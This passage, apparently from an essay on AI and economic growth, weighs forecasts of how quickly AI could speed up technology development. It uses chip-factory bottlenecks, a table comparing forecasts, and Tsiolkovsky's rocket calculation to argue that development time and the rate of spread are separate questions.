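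The case for much slower growth is strongest for chip factories. An advanced factory takes two to four years to build and depends on lithography machines from a single company, which customers have to order more than a year ahead. Making a chip takes about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, according to 2021 industry figures cited by Wang. Engineers also have to run real wafers through thousands of steps to find out what causes defects.

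On this view, AI that did all of the industry's office work at ten times human speed would raise growth in advanced chip capacity only from about 14 per cent a year to 17 or 18 per cent over the next two or three years. Capacity would still take more than four years to double. These growth rates are informed guesses, and they cover a period too short for new suppliers to make much difference. Over ten years, AI could also help the makers of lithography machines and their suppliers expand.

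| Forecast | What it covers | Assumption it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra: radical technologies within a year or two | First products | Few physical cycles, or very short ones |
| Timothy Lee: 10 to 20 years from prototype to mass use | Producing more | Slow work on reliability, cost and repair |
| Forethought: doubling in about a year | Producing more | Many factories built in parallel, each fairly quickly |
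| Chip factories: growth of 17 or 18 per cent a year | Producing more | Fixed process times and suppliers that can't expand quickly |

A first product's arrival date does not determine how long it takes to spread, which could be a few years or decades. Someone could therefore accept both Cotra's forecast for nanotechnology and the pessimistic forecast for chip factories without contradiction.

General arguments have not settled how much AI would speed up economic growth. According to 80,000 Hours, some informed people expect AI to add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, while others expect growth to peak at 1,000 per cent a year or more. Cotra says the first group relies on about 150 years of steady growth through many inventions, and expects any scenario of fast growth to have overlooked some bottlenecks. The second group relies on a much longer history, in which growth sped up, and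 thinks the known bottlenecks would lower the peak but not keep growth near 2 per cent.

Denain and Ho suggest replacing such arguments with estimates for particular technologies. An analyst would define one technology precisely, state what the AI can do and how many copies are running, and then estimate how long development would take or what resources it would need. They know of only one public example, in which Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in weeks. But Binder estimated how fast more of the system could be produced, not how long it would take to develop.

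Epoch AI also answers the objection that nobody can predict technology this far ahead. It cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Epoch AI acknowledges that it picked successful predictions to make its point. Tsiolkovsky's calculation showed that such a rocket was possible, but he could not have used it to work out how many engines would have to fail on the test stand first. An analyst estimating a new technology has the same difficulty predicting the number of cycles, whereas a company developing its tenth pump can look up how many its earlier pumps took.
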